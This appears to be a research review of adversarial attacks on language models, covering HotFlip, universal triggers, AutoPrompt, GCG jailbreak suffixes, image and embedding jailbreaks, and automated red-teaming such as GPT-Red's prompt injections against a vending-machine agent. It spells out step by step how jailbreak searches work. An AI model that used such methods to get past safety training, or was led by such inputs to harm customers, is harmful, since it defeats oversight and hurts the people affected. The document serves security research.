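When producing the next generation, the program favours the versions that came closest to fooling the classifier. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

A sentiment classifier labelled a film review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" negative with 78.0 percent confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8 percent confidence, although the new wording was no less negative.

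Replacing words one at a time can break up familiar phrases, for example by turning "high school" into "tall school". Yang and colleagues therefore let their attack replace pairs of words. In one test, a classifier labelled a news story about executive pay "Business" with 66.68 percent confidence. Replacing "New York" with "Empire State" changed the label to "Sci/Tech".

Other researchers developed gradient-guided token swaps and the 2019 universal triggers in the same period. The main techniques behind a later attack on chat models were therefore available several years before anyone combined them successfully.

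### How large was the gap?

Surveys show roughly how many papers each field produced. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) collected 47 papers on adversarial text from security, artificial intelligence, NLP and software engineering. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading computer vision and machine learning venues over three years. Most of the papers at the machine learning venues also ran their tests on image models.

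The two paper counts are hard to compare because the larger one covers later years, when the whole subject was growing, and leaves out the NLP conferences where many text papers appeared. They therefore don't show that images received nine times as much attention. The share of papers on defence is a safer comparison, because it depends less on how widely each survey searched. Only one of the 47 text papers specialised in defence. In the computer vision survey, defence was the main topic of about 40 percent of papers at vision venues and 74 percent at machine learning venues. Text researchers had hardly begun to study defences when image researchers were already devoting much of their effort to them.

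Still, "very little" was an exaggeration by 2020. Zhang and colleagues had described the topic as popular among NLP researchers a year earlier. Huq and Pervin wrote that nobody had yet introduced universal perturbations for text, but their survey describes the universal triggers of 2019. Yang and colleagues called the subject "rarely studied" but reviewed eleven earlier attacks. Authors have an incentive to say a topic is neglected, since that makes a new attack or survey look more necessary.

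### Why attacks on aligned models came late

Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had published a reliable attack on aligned models before them, given that GCG differs only slightly from earlier methods. They tentatively suggested that researchers had been working on a different problem.

An attack on a classifier is convincing only if the altered text still has a known correct label, so researchers concentrated on keeping the text close to the original. If an attacker finds a string of random words that a review classifier labels positive, this proves little, because random words have no correct label.

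A chat model that is supposed never to produce certain content should not produce it for any input, whether a clever story or a row of meaningless tokens. The attacker therefore does not need to show that the meaning of the prompt stayed the same, which Zou and colleagues consider an advantage of studying aligned models.

Earlier surveys suggest that the field had other goals. Belinkov and Glass observed in 2018 that most text attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label would do. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to produce a particular behaviour. They also observed that work on models that generate text mainly concerned translation. Wang and colleagues noted in 2021 that robustness was poorly defined for text generation, because researchers had no reliable way to score open-ended outputs. Refusal is easier to test, because a model either declines a request or attempts it.

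However, some earlier attacks did use nonsense text, including AddAny in 2017, which left the right answer in the paragraph, and the universal triggers of 2019. The explanation therefore fits the work on synonyms better than the field as a whole.

Timing probably mattered at least as much. Zou and colleagues suggest that extracting harmful content became a reasonable goal only when language models grew powerful enough. Jailbreaking also requires a model that refuses harmful requests, and a search that uses gradients requires access to that model's weights. Vicuna and Llama 2, the open chat models on which they tested GCG most closely, both came out in 2023, so researchers had at most a few months to attack them before the GCG paper appeared that July.

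Technical difficulty also contributed to the delay, as tests earlier in 2023 had found that older search methods worked poorly against aligned models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that attackers were first able to use optimisation on chat models that accept images, because they could run gradient descent on the pixels. The GCG text attack followed within weeks, and the same paper calls the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock".

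### The shift since 2023

In the summer of 2023, there was still little research on the security of large language models (LLMs). *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a review from that August, called the field "relatively novel". Only three of the 15 papers discussed in its section on vulnerabilities had passed peer review, compared with 27 of the 36 in its section on threats, which drew on papers going back to 2004.

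Growth since then has been rapid. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models:

| Year of publication | Datasets |
|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 or later | 102 |

The datasets cover social bias and other risks as well as attacks, so they measure interest in safety generally. Papers on the subject also appeared at security conferences. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and selected 72 papers from more than 1,000 candidates. Some test the security of language models, while others use the models for tasks such as finding software flaws.

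The change has been uneven across the research community. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 on the limitations of language models. Among preprints, attention shifted towards security risks and alignment. At the major NLP conferences the mix of topics stayed fairly stable, even though the number of papers on limitations grew more than twelvefold. Reasoning was still the most studied limitation, and security ranked behind generalisation, hallucination and bias.

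Research on images has continued alongside this work. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the GCG paper, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University has continued the list, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to select papers, and had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. Neither list is broken down by field, but the additions for August 2026 include papers on clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors and attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, as well as papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

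## How is a trigger found?

A trigger search starts with filler tokens and replaces them one at a time, keeping replacements that make a chosen output more likely. Checking a replacement exactly requires running the model on the new input, and there are too many possible replacements to check them all. For example, a 20-token trigger has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

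The methods that led to GCG save computation by using the gradient to roughly estimate the effect of every replacement at once. They then run the model only on promising candidates. The idea comes from a 2017 attack on text classifiers.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. It classified an item about the South African township of Soweto as "World" with 57 percent confidence. When they changed the last letter of "mood" in the item to a capital P, the classifier chose "Sci/Tech" with 95 percent confidence.

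To find such changes, HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character actually present is 1, and the others are 0. In an alphabet of only a, b and c, the letter a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0). Replacing a with b therefore means adding the vector (−1, 1, 0). HotFlip estimates the effect of this swap, or flip, on the classifier's loss as

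$$J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \approx \nabla_x J(x, y)^\top v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text in one-hot form, $y$ is its correct label and $J$ is the loss. The vector $v$ represents the flip from a to b at position $i$, and $x_i^{(a)}$ and $x_i^{(b)}$ are the entries for the two letters at that position. Each derivative measures how quickly the loss would change if its entry increased. If the derivative is 1.5 for b and 0.2 for a, the flip should raise the loss by about 1.3.

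The fast gradient sign method for images uses the same linear approximation, but it changes each pixel value only slightly. A flip changes two entries by a full 1, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

This method is fast because it needs only one forward pass (an ordinary run of the classifier) and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) to estimate the effect of every possible flip. Checking each flip exactly would take 13,800 forward passes for a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 characters.

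One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip combines several using a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step and extends all of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change up to 10 percent of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the texts, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 percent confidence. People's median accuracy on the altered texts fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent.

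HotFlip can also swap whole words, but these swaps are more likely to change the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the old one. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2 percent of those it had classified correctly.

### One trigger for a whole dataset

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and added words to it. They also looked for words that would work on every text in a dataset, so that an attacker could find them once and reuse them. Their search minimises an average loss:

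$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}\left(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)\right) \right]$$

Here $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $t$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, and the semicolon joins them. The classifier is $f$, $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for that label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Unlike HotFlip, this attack is targeted.

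The search begins with a filler trigger such as "the the the". The program adds it to a batch of texts, for example positive film reviews, and computes the average gradient over the batch. It then scores every word in the vocabulary as a replacement for the trigger word at position $i$:

$$\left[e' - e_i\right]^\top \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

This is HotFlip's estimate with embeddings in place of one-hot vectors, where $e_i$ is the current word's embedding and $e'$ is the candidate's. The candidate with the lowest score is estimated to reduce the loss the most. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than one forward pass.

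Working from left to right, the program takes the candidates with the best estimates for each position, then uses the actual loss on the batch to decide which triggers to keep in its beam search. Wallace and colleagues also tried a method closer to projected gradient descent, which took a small step through the embedding space and then chose the nearest word. It needed more steps to reach a good trigger.

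In one test, Wallace and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first. For example, "a man is playing a guitar" entails "a man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "a man is asleep". The researchers searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence. With the word "nobody", one classifier labelled 99.43 percent of the entailment examples as contradictions.

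"Nobody" suggests a negation, which could make the classifier's answer partly reasonable, but "championship" negates nothing and still reduced the same classifier's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.5 percent to 0.06 percent. The attack was much less effective on contradiction examples, where the best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

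They also attacked a film review classifier with a three-word trigger. They barred the search from using words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. The trigger it found, which included an actor's surname, cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 percent to 29.1 percent. Longer triggers worked better. One word reduced accuracy to 46 percent, and ten words reduced it to 13 percent.

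In a third test, Wallace and colleagues made a question-answering model give an answer they had chosen. They fixed the answer "new york" inside the trigger and let the search choose the words around it. When they added this trigger to paragraphs on any subject, the model answered "new york" to 46.7 percent of questions beginning with "where". They then replaced "new york" with "los angeles" without running a new search, and the success rate was 49.2 percent. The surrounding words evidently made the model treat almost any place name as the answer.

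Finally, they attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. They searched for six tokens that would make 30 handwritten racist sentences more probable. With the resulting trigger, 63 of 100 sampled outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. This was an attack on open-ended text generation four years before GCG, but it was not a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

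### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed the next version of the search in *AutoPrompt* to study what language models learn in pretraining, not to attack them. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text. A researcher can test such a model's knowledge of sentiment by giving it a film review followed by "this movie was" and a blank. If the model gives "fantastic" a higher probability than "terrible", it has classified the review as positive. But a poor result is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or the researcher may have worded the prompt badly.

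AutoPrompt searches for the wording instead. It adds the same few trigger tokens to every review and adjusts them to make the correct label more probable. In each step it considers one trigger position and shortlists $k$ tokens for it:

$$\mathcal{V}_{cand} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k} \left[ e_w^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{prompt}) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, and $p(y \mid x_{prompt})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$ for the review with its trigger. The gradient is taken at the position being considered. The formula leaves out the old token's embedding because it would change every candidate's score by the same amount. The program then runs the model with each shortlisted token and keeps the best result.

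Wallace and colleagues had also checked candidates by their actual loss, but they used a beam search, which keeps several triggers at a time, while AutoPrompt keeps only one. AutoPrompt also uses one batch of examples to shortlist tokens and another to compute their actual loss, which makes it less likely to choose a token that happens to suit the first batch.

The prompts AutoPrompt found read like gibberish but worked better than a handwritten one. The best for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 percent with the handwritten prompt. On a test of factual knowledge, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent for the best earlier prompts. The same kind of search can make a model more or less accurate,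 depending on the target output.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Safety-trained chat models were available by early 2023, but the older searches mostly failed against them. GCG combined a suitable target with a small change to AutoPrompt.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that made the model begin its answer affirmatively, for example with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. They chose not to target a particular harmful answer because a request usually has many answers that would satisfy the attacker, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker writes down. An answer to one request also can't be used as the target for another.

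The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the model's full input, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix. The $H$ tokens of the opening are $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$. The loss is 0 when the opening has probability 1, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. The search may change only the suffix.

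Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. For each position, it shortlists the tokens with the largest estimated reductions in loss.
3. It draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists and runs the model on each, which gives the exact loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest exact loss and starts the next round from the new suffix.

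In the name "greedy coordinate gradient", the coordinates are the token positions, and the gradient supplies a shortlist of replacement tokens for each one. The search is greedy because each round it takes the best swap it has just checked. The published algorithm does this even if that swap is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt in steps 2 and 3. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and makes all its checks there, while GCG spreads the same number of checks over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues called this a "seemingly minor change" but found it made a large difference.

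The search still takes a lot of computation. In the reported experiments, each round shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 swaps, and checked 512 of them. Over 500 rounds, that is 256,000 exact checks for one suffix. Even so, each round checked fewer than one in a thousand of the possible single-token swaps.

### A worked round

The model in the earlier example, which refuses requests for pancake recipes, gave a probability of about 0.00729 to a four-token helpful opening that starts with "Sure". The loss is therefore $-\ln 0.00729 \approx 4.92$. The word "Sure" alone accounts for 4.61 of this, because the model gives it a probability of only 0.01.

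In an example with invented numbers, the attacker adds a suffix of three exclamation marks, which we assume has no effect by itself. The program computes the gradient of the loss and shortlists two replacement tokens for each position. At the second position, the gradient's entry is 0.4 for the exclamation mark and −2.1 for "violin". Swapping in "violin" would therefore change the loss by an estimated $-2.1 - 0.4 = -2.5$, from 4.92 to 2.42. The program then samples four of the six shortlisted swaps and computes the exact loss for each.

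| Position | New token | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | maple | 3.82 | 4.10 | 1.7% |
| 1 | quartz | 4.02 | not checked | |
| 2 | violin | 2.42 | 5.30 | 0.5% |
| 2 | Tuesday | 3.32 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 3 | harbour | 3.52 | not checked | |
| 3 | seven | 4.22 | 3.90 | 2.0% |

"Violin" has by far the best estimate, but it makes the opening less likely. A program that used only the gradient would have chosen "violin". GCG chooses "Tuesday", which raises the probability of the opening from 0.7 percent to 5.0 percent.

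AutoPrompt tries swaps at only one position per round. If it had chosen the first or third position for this round, it would not have tried "Tuesday" in the second, however many tokens it checked. GCG can also miss good swaps. In this example, it didn't test "harbour", which might have worked better than "Tuesday".

The gradient depends on the whole input, so the program computes it again in the next round, now that the suffix contains "Tuesday". "Violin" might be useful in another position or alongside other words. The rounds continue until the opening is likely enough or the program reaches its limit.

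### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues tested GCG in the white-box setting on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared it with AutoPrompt and two other methods, GBDA and PEZ, which use continuous optimisation to choose tokens.

In the stricter test, the attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string, with an average length of 16 tokens. In the other, it had to make the model attempt a harmful request, in any words. The table shows the percentage of successes, with 100 strings and 100 requests for each model:

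| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | Request, Vicuna | Request, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is largest when the model must output an exact string, where one wrong token counts as a failure. Even if a model gave each of 16 target tokens a probability of 95 percent, the whole string would have a probability of only 44 percent. When the goal was only to make the model answer a single request, AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on Vicuna and came within 11 percentage points of it on Llama 2.

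With Llama 2, GCG did as well on exact strings as on requests, but the two tests used different prompts. For exact strings, the adversarial tokens made up the user's entire message, so there was no harmful request for the model to refuse.

### Later search methods

GCG is still a standard baseline. A 2026 study, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, uses it as the representative token-level attack. Many later methods keep its basic loop and change the target, the starting suffix, or where the adversarial tokens go.

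Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, identify two weaknesses in the loop. The first is that GCG continues from only one suffix in each round. The suffix with the lowest loss in that round may not improve much further, while a discarded one might have led to a much better result. Wallace and colleagues' beam search, which kept several candidates, reduced this risk somewhat.

The second weakness appears when the search looks for one suffix that works on many requests by minimising their average loss. The loss measures the probability of a fixed opening, so it usually stays above zero even after the model has started to comply. The search can therefore keep lowering the loss on a request where the suffix already works while making no progress on the harder ones.

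Xiao and colleagues replaced one long search with several short ones and continued only the most promising. When choosing which searches to continue, they gave extra weight to the hardest requests. With the same total number of rounds, this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7 percent to 78.7 percent. In the same tests, I-GCG, which was designed to improve on GCG, did worse than GCG both without the change (29.8 percent) and with it (66.8 percent), so an improvement reported in one experiment may not carry over to another.

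Other researchers have tried to avoid running a new search each time. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had already found, so that it could generate similar ones. The network took 0.04 seconds per request, compared with 3.46 seconds for an earlier generator. They counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those for a single suffix.

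To explain why generated suffixes should work, Rajput and colleagues offer an inequality:

$$\left|\text{Succ}(p_\theta) - \text{Succ}(p_A)\right| \leq \|p_\theta - p_A\|_{TV}$$

$p_A$ is the distribution of the collected suffixes, $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the generated ones, and Succ is the average success rate of suffixes drawn from a given distribution. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no suffix in common. If the generator wrote only new suffixes, the distance would be 1 and the inequality would guarantee nothing, since two success rates can't differ by more than 1. The experiments are better evidence that the generator works.

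AI agents now design search algorithms that outperform those written by people, mostly by recombining earlier methods, according to *Claudini* (2026).

### Search programs and human attackers

Programs are far better than people at fooling image classifiers, because nobody can look at a photograph and work out which way to nudge thousands of pixel values. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent, break defences against adversarial images more effectively than any person could.

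People have an advantage in attacking language models because they already know how to persuade and mislead in words. Nasr and Carlini co-authored the GCG paper, but two years later they and their colleagues wrote that automated attacks were slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely outperformed them. They considered gradient-based searches "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly with text.

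People also outperformed automated attacks in an earlier comparison. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024), people attacked models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences for which automated attacks had reported success rates below 10 percent. But the automated attacks had only one turn each, while the 537 successful human conversations averaged 5.4 prompts, so some of the difference may have come from the extra turns.

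Nasr and colleagues organised a competition in which more than 500 participants tried to get prompt injections past several defences. They also tested a program in which a language model suggested changes to an attack and a genetic algorithm kept the best versions. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the program succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the participants in 100 percent. But a case counted as a success for the participants if any of them managed it, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the program.

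By 2026, an automated attacker had done much better than people in at least one test. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT‑Red when an attack succeeded and rewarded the defending models when they resisted it and completed their task. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

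OpenAI then compared GPT‑Red with human testers on prompt injection scenarios that it had not seen in training. Against GPT-5.1, an older model by then, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human testers. In a separate trial, GPT‑Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

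These results overturn the general claim that people are better than programs at attacking language models, but they don't show that token searches now outperform people. GPT‑Red sends a prompt, looks at the response and tries again, much as a human tester does. It doesn't follow a gradient through the target model to find a string of tokens. The automated attackers that have come closest to human performance, or exceeded it, are language models that write in ordinary language. OpenAI still plans to use human testers alongside GPT‑Red.

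## How much of the difficulty comes from text being discrete?

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked aligned models through both text and images. Their image attacks always succeeded, but their text attacks nearly always failed. A month later, GCG succeeded through text, so adversarial triggers did exist and the discreteness of text had only made them hard to find.

The contrast does not isolate the effect of discreteness, because an attacker also has far more to adjust in an image than in text. Later experiments partly separate these two factors.

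### Two text attacks on Vicuna

Carlini and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens in otherwise harmless conversations. They allowed each attack 30 adversarial tokens and counted it as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

They used two existing methods. ARCA changes one token at a time and uses gradients to shortlist replacements, much as AutoPrompt does. GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. The table shows their success rates when the adversarial tokens came after the user's question:

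| Model | Alignment training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | None | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning | 8% | 1% |

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with further training. The fall from 61 to 8 percent could mean that alignment made the model robust, or that ARCA was too weak to find the triggers that remained.

### Were the models robust or the attacks weak?

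To find out, Carlini and colleagues gave the attacks problems that they knew had solutions. They built each problem by brute force:

1. They took a piece of text such as "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama".
2. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of it and recorded the token that GPT-2 produced next.
3. They chose a rare result as the target. After "The first name [Barack", for example, GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket.
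4. They asked the attack to find any sequence that produced the same target.

They set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million worked. They also tried giving the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed:

| Tokens allowed | Problems ARCA solved | Problems GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
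| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every problem had a solution, so any score below 100 percent meant the search had missed some. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was robust.

They were not evidence that Vicuna had triggers, either. Carlini and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute, and they used targets that were not toxic. The problems were also harder than the original task on GPT-2, where ARCA had succeeded 84 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attack that failed on GPT-2 was unlikely to succeed on an aligned model, because aligned models are harder to attack.

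### The same models attacked through images

A vision-language model accepts images and text and replies in text. In the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a component often called a projector converts these into vectors like token embeddings. The language model processes these vectors alongside the user's words. The vectors do not have to match any word in the model's vocabulary, so an attacker can move them gradually by changing the pixels.

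Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, with a perturbation budget so large that it hardly mattered. They succeeded every time. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance between the starting image and the successful one:

| Model | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 |
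| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | 100% | 2.51 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

According to the paper's caption to these figures, LLaVA is ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the distortions for the other models are only about 3 to 4.5 times as large as LLaVA's. These distortions are also not the smallest that would have worked, since the attack stopped when it succeeded.

MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its developers added vision to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Some input vectors could clearly make Vicuna produce toxic text. But real tokens correspond to only a few tens of thousands of points in the embedding space, and it was possible that no sequence of them would have the same effect.

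Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, because the image attacks had shown that suitable input vectors existed and the text attacks had missed solutions known to exist. GCG supported the conjecture the following month, although its tests used harmful requests and harmful strings instead of toxic phrases in harmless conversations.

### Images and text of equal length

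Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared images and text more directly in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They optimised one image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable, then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests. The image also made the model more likely to comply with requests on subjects the sentences did not cover, such as disinformation.

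They then ran a text attack with the same model, sentences and loss. It used AutoPrompt's search and 32 tokens, because an image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4. The table shows how often the model produced the harmful content:

| Type of request | Harmless image | Adversarial image, budget 16/255 | Adversarial image, no budget | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
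| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still did worse than the unrestricted image on every type of request. On violence and crime, it did worse than no attack. Even the image with a budget of 16/255 reached a lower loss than the text attack, though the text attack produced more disinformation.

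Although the two attacks had equal length, the image attack had far more possible inputs. Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about $10^{362507}$ possible images of the size they used, compared with at most $10^{128}$ sequences of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. They also cautioned that better discrete search might narrow the gap between the attacks, and AutoPrompt was indeed weaker than GCG.

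### Attacks on embeddings

An attacker who has a model's weights can get continuous control over its input without using an image. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added vectors after the embeddings of a harmful request. They did not require these vectors to match real tokens, and they adjusted all of them at once using the sign of the gradient, as in the image attacks.

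Vectors optimised separately for each request succeeded on nearly 100 percent of requests to every open model attacked. On Vicuna, adding one vector was enough to succeed on 99.4 percent. However, an attack counted as a success if the model complied at any step of the optimisation. The success rate was as low as 68.5 percent when judged only at the first step where the model gave the target opening.

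This attack does not work on a chatbot that accepts only text, because the attacker cannot type an arbitrary vector. The attacker has to turn the vectors back into tokens, and those tokens may no longer jailbreak the model.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, found a better way to do this. During their search, each position in the suffix holds a mixture of tokens, such as 70 percent "maple" and 30 percent "harbour". The model reads the weighted average of their embeddings:

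$$\bar{e}_i = \sum_{v} X_{iv}\, e_v, \qquad X_{iv} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_v X_{iv} = 1$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $X_{iv}$ is its share of position $i$. After each gradient step, the program restores the shares to valid values and pushes them towards a single token. It then takes the token with the largest share at each position, tests the resulting string on the model, and keeps the best string found so far.

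With about a minute of computation per request, this method succeeded on 87 percent of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83 percent for GCG and 40 percent for GBDA. Gradient descent can therefore find triggers in text. GBDA's earlier failures were partly due to the way it blends tokens, and may also have been due to its settings. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, GBDA's success rate on Vicuna was only 4 percent, whereas Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations before choosing one.

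Discreteness was still an obstacle. Geisler and colleagues note that their program sometimes took many steps to find a better string, and that effective mixtures of tokens seem much easier to find than effective strings of real tokens.

### Discreteness or size?

Restricting an attacker to real tokens removes the smooth path that a gradient could follow and greatly reduces the number of possible inputs. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, argues that the number of possible inputs matters most.

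Fort altered language models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, just after the tokens were converted to vectors. He measured how many output tokens he could dictate exactly. The maximum grew in proportion to the number of positions he altered, and in some models altering one position was enough to dictate about 100 tokens.

He also tried replacing real tokens in a small model with 70 million parameters. He had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one token of output, compared with about 1/24 of a position when he altered activations. Altering activations was therefore about 190 times as effective per position.

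Most of this advantage may come from activations containing more information than tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each contains 8,192 bits, or about 500 times as many. The model probably does not use all 16 bits of each number, which would bring the ratio closer to the measured 190. Fort concludes that a bit of control over tokens is about as effective as a bit of control over activations, to within a factor of two.

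If this is right, text is hard to attack mainly because each token gives the attacker little control. But Fort's experiments measured how well an attacker could control the exact output of fairly small models, not whether an attacker could make a model stop refusing.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested discreteness more directly. They attacked Chameleon, a model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This conversion rounds the image's vectors to the nearest available tokens, so a gradient cannot pass through it. They trained small networks to imitate the conversion smoothly and optimised images through these "shortcuts". They then tested the same images with the shortcut in place and with the real conversion:

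| Attack | With the shortcut | With the real conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image, shortcut that outputs embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, shortcut that outputs token probabilities | 71.3% | 47.5% |

GCG succeeded on 63.8 percent of the same requests using 20 text tokens. With a shortcut, the images succeeded more often than GCG, but without one they succeeded less often, even though they supplied about 50 times as many tokens. Since the model, requests and images stayed the same, the rounding caused the drop in the images' success rate. The size of the drop is less certain, because the attack was sensitive to its settings. Changing one setting cut the success rate with a shortcut from 71.3 to 12.9 percent, so a better-tuned attack might show a smaller drop.

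With MiniGPT-4, the original comparison by Carlini and colleagues shows that Vicuna's unchanged weights would produce toxic text if the input vectors were right. It cannot show how much of the gap between 8 and 100 percent was due to the lack of a smooth path, the smaller number of possible inputs, or the weakness of ARCA. The other models' results are harder to interpret because their developers retrained parts of them when adding vision. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) note in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that this can accidentally remove safety training.

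### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

The freedom that makes images easy to optimise may also make the resulting attacks less effective against other models. Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open vision-language models. Images optimised against one model always jailbroke it, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

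An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but it still failed on every model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that the search can find an image that jailbreaks all eight models without finding anything that works more generally.

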